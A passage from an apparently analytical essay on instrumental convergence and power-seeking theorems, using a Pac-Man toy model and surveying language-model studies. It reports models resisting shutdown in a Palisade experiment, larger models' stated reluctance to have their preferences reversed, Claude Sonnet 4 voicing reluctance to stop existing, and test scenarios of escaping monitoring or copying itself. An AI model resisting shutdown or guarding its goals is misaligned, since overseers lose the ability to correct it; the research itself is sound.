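If the risk is fixed at 20%, four of the six goals favour the bid when c is small, and all six do once c passes 0.25. The orbit share rises to 100% as Pac-Man becomes more capable, even though he chooses perfectly throughout. A more capable agent would probably also face a lower risk of failure, which would have the same effect. This matches the popular claim about power-seeking in full, but the rise is caused by the size of the prize and the odds of winning it.

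The result depends heavily on what Pac-Man gets if he does nothing. Suppose he is certain to get the apple. The apple ranks first under two of the six goals, and under those he refuses any risk, even for absolute power, so the orbit share can't rise above four sixths. Tarsney makes the same qualification, that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless they already expect something very good without it or would lose a lot by seeking it.

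He therefore thinks instrumental convergence will be more useful for predicting what future AI agents do if they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If they instead have many rivals, as people do now, seeking power may be dangerous and may rule out things an agent wants, such as a quiet private life. Knowing that power is generally useful may then do little to help predict what they will do.

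One agent's control over outcomes also needn't come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

### When neither option has more power

In most real choices, an agent gains some possibilities and loses others, so all four definitions may fail to rank the options. Tarsney proves that no definition could rank every pair of positions and still predict the choices of random agents. His proof compares two kinds of control. With three outcomes, one option lets the agent eliminate an outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

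| Utilities of the three outcomes | Eliminating the worst | Boosting the best | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 8 | Eliminate |
| 10, 5, 0 | 7.5 | 7 | Eliminate |
| 10, 2, 0 | 6 | 6.4 | Boost |
| 10, 0, 0 | 5 | 6 | Boost |

Both options treat the outcomes alike, so reassigning a goal's values among them never changes the agent's choice. The agent eliminates under every goal in the orbit of 10, 5 and 0 but boosts under every goal in the orbit of 10, 2 and 0, and the choice switches when the middle outcome is worth 3⅓. A symmetric distribution could put nearly all of its probability on goals of either kind, so assuming ignorance about which outcomes an agent prefers isn't enough to predict what it will do.

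Tarsney describes this as a difference between agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please. An agent that finds most outcomes excellent wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes terrible wants a better chance of the few good ones. In the tree above, if death is worth 0, an easily pleased agent with utilities of 10, 10 and 0 would accept up to a one-third risk of death for absolute power, while a hard-to-please agent with utilities of 10, 0 and 0 would accept up to two thirds.

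A numerical score for power doesn't solve the problem. Tarsney considers a score that takes the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes, then averages these probabilities over all the sets. Eliminating scores about 0.69 and boosting about 0.65, yet agents that are hard to please still boost. The two kinds of agent agree only when one position offers so much control that neither kind would do better in the other position. Absolute power is such a position, because an agent that has it never does worse than it would with either option here.

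### What random desires favour

Gallow also studies a perfectly rational agent, a superintelligence he calls Sia, but is much more sceptical. He models her desires by randomly drawing a value for how well each possible world satisfies them. The draws are independent, and each comes from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average.

His possible worlds are more detailed than Tarsney's outcomes because they include what Sia did to bring them about. If she wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may prefer not to interrupt her work to take over the world, even if she could calculate more digits afterwards. In these "grand world" decisions, being alive and doing nothing is a different result from being dead. The argument that survival includes death therefore fails, because a living agent can't get every result that a dead one can.

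If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. This limits how strong any bias can be in a single choice among more acts. No act can have more than a 50% chance of being best, because it would have to beat all its rivals, and it has only a 50% chance of beating any given one.

Within that limit, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that could lead to many different worlds averages good results with bad ones, so its expected utility is rarely extreme, which makes it less likely to be the highest of several. If the desirability of each world follows a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a fair coin flip and 0.58 for an even three-way draw. Offered these three,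 Sia would choose the certain result 37.5% of the time, the coin flip 32.4% and the three-way draw 30.1%. In Gallow's own illustration, three acts have chances of being chosen of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that any act among three has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, and any act among four at least 12.5%.

It's hard to see how this bias would make an agent seek power. If anything, Gallow thinks it may count against Sia making herself smarter, because she can't predict what she would choose afterwards. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may also leave more to chance than destroying it.

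He does find that Sia is more likely than not to preserve her desires in simple cases. Suppose she can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that makes her choose a. She compares one world in which her desires have changed with the better of two in which they haven't. If the three worlds' values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the general idea behind this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

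Gallow's remaining bias is the closest to the power-seeking theorems. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for another. With five prizes, she has a four-in-five chance of waiting on the first day, because each prize is equally likely to be the best. This chance matches the n/(n + 1) share for perfect agents and grows with the number of prizes.

But an agent can endanger itself by seeking more choices later. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. He supposes she is equally likely to adopt any plan. With at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin by playing. On average, she would survive 47% of the time, although taking the safe option at the start would guarantee her survival. The example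 is contrived, since playing is the only way to get more choices, but an agent making a dangerous bid for resources might be in a similar position.

### Does power become cheaper?

Gallow concludes from these biases that rationality gives at best weak support to the idea that a superintelligence would cause catastrophe by default. He points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail.

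The downsides of seeking power seem to depend partly on an agent's abilities, so a superintelligence might face much smaller ones. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so claims about small downsides are claims about the agent's desires. That seems only half right, because Sia's desires determine how much she minds spending a day on fundraising, but her abilities determine how long the fundraising takes and how likely it is to fail. In the tree above, lowering p makes the bid more attractive to every agent that prefers success to death, whatever else it wants.

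Gallow's assumptions also allow a strong bias toward taking power when doing so involves little risk or sacrifice. Suppose Sia can do nothing and get one of three worlds at random, each equally likely, or take control with no risk of failure and choose among three other worlds. If the desirability of each world is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, she takes control about 81% of the time. With ten worlds on each side, she does so over 99% of the time. None of the decisions Gallow works through includes an act like gaining money or computing power, which would make many later plans more likely to succeed. His results are therefore stronger evidence that power isn't always attractive than that it is rarely attractive.

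In an online discussion of the draft, Gallow said that objections should target how he spread probabilities over Sia's desires, and asked which distribution his critics would use. One answer is that agents may care much more about final results than about how they get them. A distribution that reflected this would bring his decisions closer to Tarsney's.

### Dreamland

Thorstad, who doubts that counting permutations tells us much about an actual agent, also challenges the theorems with an example he calls Dreamland.

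In Turner and colleagues' environments, shutdown is a single state with no exit. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave and can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside. The theorem then implies that most permutations favour Dreamland.

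We can try this on Pac-Man by replacing death with a hundred kinds of sheep to count. There are now 102 outcomes, two of them fruits. If each has a different utility, a perfectly rational Pac-Man goes for a fruit for only about 2% of the utility functions in the orbit, compared with two thirds before, even though he is just as rational.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If most agents would go to Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead value all the sheep alike because it realises they are much the same, replacing one shutdown state with many wouldn't change its behaviour much. In that case, we can't use the number of states to judge how likely the agent is to accept shutdown.

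The better reply accepts that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick. If Pac-Man's goal treats all the sheep as one outcome, there are three distinct outcomes again and two thirds of the orbit favours a fruit. The counting argument then applies only to differences that an agent's goals might plausibly track. Arguably, the futures open to a powerful agent differ in more of these ways than a hundred kinds of sheep do, but that is a claim about goals and needs a separate argument.

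The engineering fix is also harder in practice than in the model, where nothing can interrupt an agent once it enters Dreamland. A real computer counting sheep can lose power, or its owner can unplug it, so an agent that cares about the count has a reason to secure its electricity supply before it starts.

### Agents that learn what their makers want

Thorstad's deeper objection is about how an agent gets its goal. He thinks the counting argument is most naturally read to mean that an agent willing to shut down was lucky, because it could easily have had any of the permuted goals instead. The theorems can't establish this because they don't model how agents learn values. An intelligent agent with some capacity for moral learning, trained in reasonably well-chosen environments, might be very unlikely to end up with most of the permuted goals.

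Thorstad argues that agents learn less distorted goals as they become more capable and meet a wider range of situations, which could reduce power-seeking. A simple agent trained to open chests with keys ended up collecting keys and ignoring chests. He thinks a system that has learned from text on nearly every subject is much less likely to make that mistake. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

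An obvious reply is that an agent can understand human values without sharing them. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is better evidence of what it understands than of what it would do if it could gain power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already separated moral understanding from moral motivation. He allowed that someone might claim a superintelligence would lack the motivation, but insisted that this claim requires an argument. That is fair, and the claim that motivation will improve along with understanding equally requires one.

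The same earlier paper objects that the theorems leave out designers' choices. It argues that if a good reward function has many bad permutations, this shows at most that designers should use some judgement, but we want to know what happens when they do. Tarsney agrees that a default tendency isn't a forecast. In his reconstruction, the argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that developers will struggle to be confident, before deployment, that they have trained the tendency out. He doesn't defend that premise, and says it is unclear how hard alignment will be.

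Turner sees most of the danger in the same place. He agrees that designers who knew enough about the goal they were specifying could rule out most of the power-seeking permutations. In his example, an agent sees a green pixel whenever it has sought power, and the designers know that its utility function scores any such history as zero. But he thinks relying on such knowledge is risky, because much of the alignment problem comes from not knowing what a specified objective will lead to. He argues that the more ways there are to get the goal wrong, the more likely it is that someone will.

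Turner also doubts that the tendency depends on exact symmetry, because he expects agents would still stay alive if irregular randomness were added to their environment. That is plausible, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, which would hold even in a perfectly symmetric environment.

The disagreement with Thorstad depends on what mistakes in an agent's goal look like. The number of bad possibilities matters if mistakes scramble the goal, as Turner says, but if they only distort it slightly, most of the permutations are unlikely, however many there are. Even in the scrambled case, the chance of a mistake matters at least as much as the number of options. Suppose an agent accepts death when its makers get its goal right, and when they get it wrong, its goal is a random permutation of 10, 0 and 0 (with more zeros if there are more fruits).

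| Chance that the goal is wrong | Survival with two fruits | Survival with a thousand fruits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Going from two fruits to any larger number multiplies the chance of survival by at most 1.5. Cutting the rate of mistakes by a third cancels that increase, so a modest improvement in learning goals could outweigh an enormous increase in options. But the table shows only how often an agent seeks power, and an agent with a thousand options may do far more damage when its goal is wrong. If its mistakes became half as common but ten times as harmful, the expected harm would be five times as great.

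## Language models trained and tested at different strengths

In the Pac-Man example, we could fix the six goals and the three outcomes and change only how rational Pac-Man was. Language models are harder to compare this way because nobody writes down their utilities, and a large model usually differs from a small one in training data, tuning, preferences and abilities, as well as in how well it pursues a goal.

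A clean test would vary only how strongly one model optimizes, giving it every reshuffled version of a goal and the same options each time. Researchers don't seem to have run such a test yet. They have compared trained agents with random ones, large models with small ones, and long reasoning with short reasoning, but each comparison leaves goals uncontrolled, changes something besides optimization strength, or measures something other than whether the agent chooses power.

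### Reward training against random play

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, is a rough counterpart to the Pac-Man who errs at each step. It consists of 134 text-based games in which the player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Labels on each scene record how much physical energy, money, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being the player gains. A player's power score is the total of these gains over a playthrough.

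In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several agents on ten of these games. They trained a separate reinforcement learning agent on each game for 50,000 steps and scaled the power scores so that an agent picking actions at random gets 100.

| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Power score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Language model (LLaMA 2 7B), no training on the games | 12.8 | 101 |
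| Trained on reward | 29.7 | 164 |
| Trained on reward, with a penalty for harmful actions | 27.7 | 106 |

Training on reward raised the power score by 64%, which fits the popular claim, but some of the increase may come from longer games. The score is a sum, so an agent that survives for more scenes can collect more power without preferring it. Longer games could also help explain why the trained agent's totals for stealing, deception and killing rose by between 34% and 62%.

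The agent with the penalty lost value during training for actions that a classifier predicted to be immoral, harmful to others or power-seeking. It still earned 93% of the other trained agent's points, with only about a tenth of the extra power, so most of the extra power doesn't seem to have been necessary for scoring well.

The language model was hardly better than the random agent at the games, so its low power score isn't evidence of restraint. All the agents played the same games and started with the same options, but each game had a single goal that its designers had chosen, so the experiment can't show what would happen if someone reshuffled the points. It also compares only two amounts of reward training, none and 50,000 steps, so it can't show whether power-seeking rises steadily in between.

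### More capable models and their preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025) compares 23 language models, ranked by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. The researchers asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 that included receiving a kayak and becoming chief technology officer of Google. They used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome.

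The more capable models were more rational in several textbook senses. They had fewer circular preferences, with cycles in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The values they assigned to gambles were closer to the gambles' expected utility. On open-ended questions, they were more likely to name the option they valued most, and the largest did so more than 60% of the time.

More capable models didn't value power more. The researchers scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, then measured how well these scores correlated with each model's utilities. For power that involves no coercion, the correlation was moderately positive and showed no trend with capability. For power that requires physical force, the correlation fell as capability increased. The larger models generally had a strong dislike of such outcomes, though a few capable models did not.

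This is evidence against a simple link between rationality and wanting power, but the models' goals were not held constant across models. More capable models had more similar utilities, perhaps because they learned from overlapping text. Developers may also have trained their best models more carefully to reject coercion, and either difference could hide an effect of rationality.

A model that answers inconsistently will tend to show only a weak correlation between power and utility, whatever it prefers. More consistent answers would show an existing preference more clearly, just as a lower temperature made each Pac-Man choose more consistently. The larger models' aversion to coercion may therefore partly reflect a preference that smaller models also had but expressed less reliably.

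One result does fit instrumental convergence. The larger models were less willing to accept futures in which their preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. An agent that wants to achieve its current goals has a reason to keep them. But the experiment measured only stated preferences, and *Utility Engineering* doesn't claim that current models actively resist having their values changed.

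The paper also describes retraining Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the rate at which it named its own favourite option fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. The retraining therefore changed the model's goal a good deal but its strength of optimization fairly little. A test of the popular claim would do nearly the reverse, keeping the preferences fixed and changing the strength.

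More capable models may not be less noisy. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, a tendency to make the same mistake each time, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. As models became more capable, the share of error due to variance fell on easy tasks but tended to rise on hard ones.

The share of error due to variance can rise even as the amount of random error falls. If a model's error falls from 40 to 20 points while the share due to variance rises from 30% to 50%, the random part falls from 12 points to 10. Still, the finding makes it risky to treat a larger model as the same agent at a lower temperature. Gaining a lot of power is presumably a hard task, and on hard tasks capable models' failures may look more like accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

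### Opposite instructions

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, varied model size and the prompt's instructions. The test used 76 scenarios that invite a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself, escape monitoring or gain access it shouldn't have. One version of the prompt ended by encouraging the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other ended by forbidding deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. GPT-5.2 judged the responses.

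The models were two sizes of Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each size came in a base version trained only to predict text, an "instruct" version tuned to follow instructions, and a "thinking" version tuned for longer reasoning. The last column below is the simple average of the two rates.

| Model | Rate when encouraged | Rate when forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 44.7% |
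| 30B base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 42.7% |
| 4B instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 38.0% |
| 30B instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 42.3% |
| 4B thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 45.8% |
| 30B thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 38.7% |

The larger instruct model seeks power more often than the smaller one when the prompt encourages it, and slightly less often when the prompt forbids it. The larger model seems to choose more decisively, as the Pac-Man agent does when its temperature falls. The average over the two prompts has no consistent trend, since it rises with size for the instruct models and falls for the other two pairs.

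But the experiment used only two prompts, far short of a full orbit, and neither was neutral, so we can't tell what the models would do by default. The differences between sizes are also small. The percentages for the tuned models fit 71 scored responses, which would make the gap between 4.2% and 2.8% a single response. Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into differences of a few percentage points.

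Reversing the instruction in the prompt changed the rate by 35 to 79 points, while going from the small model to the large one changed it by at most 10. The base models responded least to the reversal, so tuning seems to have made the models easier to redirect. This partly fits Turner and Tadepalli's expectation that better training makes agents more retargetable, but the tuned models were also much easier to redirect towards restraint.

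### Shutdown and clearer instructions

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses an experiment in which capability at first seems to make a large difference to whether models resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

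An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the models should comply even if shutdown interrupted their task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Stating that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

Greater capability might explain the high rates of resistance at the start, since a model can resist only if it is able to get round the script. It doesn't explain why one sentence ended GPT-5's resistance completely but left Grok 4 resisting nearly three times in four. Both models were among the most capable in the test. They probably differed less in capability than in the priority they gave the instruction over finishing the maths.

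Changing the instructions changed the models' goals but not their options. At first, the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown mattered to anyone. Thorstad also describes a follow-up in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, which was to keep asking for problems, and the models stopped resisting. They also stopped when the team instead explained that it would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist after hearing that.

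Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one of the 13 models, and that most of the other results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems fair for the results with clear instructions, but it understates the resistance in the original results, where o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. All three models date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to newer systems.

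### Temperature and reasoning length

Changing how a single model runs isolates the strength of optimization better, because the model's training stays the same. One way to do this is to change the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each word fragment. None of these experiments compares the same model's power-seeking at different temperatures.

Such a comparison could also mislead, because a lower sampling temperature makes a model do more of whatever it already does most, which may be a cautious habit rather than the pursuit of its goal. Suppose for simplicity that sampling temperature acted on whole outcomes, and that developers had trained Pac-Man with a penalty of b = 5 for departing from a base that dies 98% of the time. If death is the outcome he values least, the penalised-training formula gives him a 9.3% chance of survival. Halving the sampling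 temperature squares each outcome's probability before rescaling, which lowers his chance to 0.6%. Halving b instead raises it from 9.3% to 38.7%.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) kept the temperature fixed for each model and varied how long it reasoned before answering. They varied the reasoning with instructions such as "think harder" and a reasoning budget or, for OpenAI's models, with a built-in effort setting. They tested nine models on multiple-choice questions from an earlier study by Perez and colleagues. In one question, the model is told that its developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the current one, and is asked whether it is okay with that.

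On 953 questions about survival, longer reasoning had opposite effects on how often different models chose the answer that accepts being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 60% with no reasoning to 47% with long reasoning, while OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76% and DeepSeek R1 stayed at about 71% to 72%. On 998 questions about seeking power, every model except Qwen3 32B, eight of the nine, showed little change or had already reached the limit of the scale.

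The questions, the answer choices and each model's weights were the same at every reasoning length, so this comparison is better controlled than one between different models. The models' goals are still unknown, and no one reshuffled them. The answers are also only statements, not actions. With long reasoning, Sonnet 4 described a reluctance to stop existing, but often questioned whether that reluctance was real or simulated.

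Longer reasoning isn't always better reasoning either. Gema and colleagues found that Claude models, including Sonnet 4, got worse at trivial counting questions surrounded by irrelevant maths puzzles when they reasoned for longer. Sonnet 4's growing reluctance to be switched off could therefore come from clearer thinking, or it could be another case of longer reasoning making its answers worse. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that larger reasoning budgets made errors more consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

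### Randomly drawn goals

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, treat goals more as the theorems do, favoring none. In one test, a model tries to reach a randomly chosen square on a four-by-four grid with six movable boxes. In another, it tries to move four disks on three rods into a randomly chosen arrangement. Changing the model's prompt does not change the puzzle's rules or possible states.

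They measure empowerment by what the agent actually does, not by what it could do. Agents told to reason step by step had about 0.19 bits of empowerment on the grid and 0.29 bits in the disk puzzle, compared with 0.01 and 0.09 bits without that instruction. Letting a model remember up to three previous steps raised its empowerment in the disk puzzle from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

This is fairly good evidence that better reasoning and memory give an agent more control across a range of goals. It doesn't show that the agent chooses positions with more options when it doesn't need them. One could test for that in the same puzzles by counting how often agents with random goals move to states from which they can still reach more arrangements.

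The effect of model size was less regular. Empowerment rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family but not in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2. In simulated customer service for an airline, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74. For a shop, the order reversed because the smaller models kept inventing invalid commands. These produced a variety of error messages, which the measure counted as influence over the environment, although the agents accomplished almost nothing.

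Song and colleagues also tested whether agents could gain access they needed. They changed a shopping website's administration page so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do any of 182 tasks. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in 137 times. GPT-4o without that memory and the smaller GPT-4o-mini both failed to log in. Every task required the login, so all three agents had the same reason to seek access, but only the most competent one could get it.
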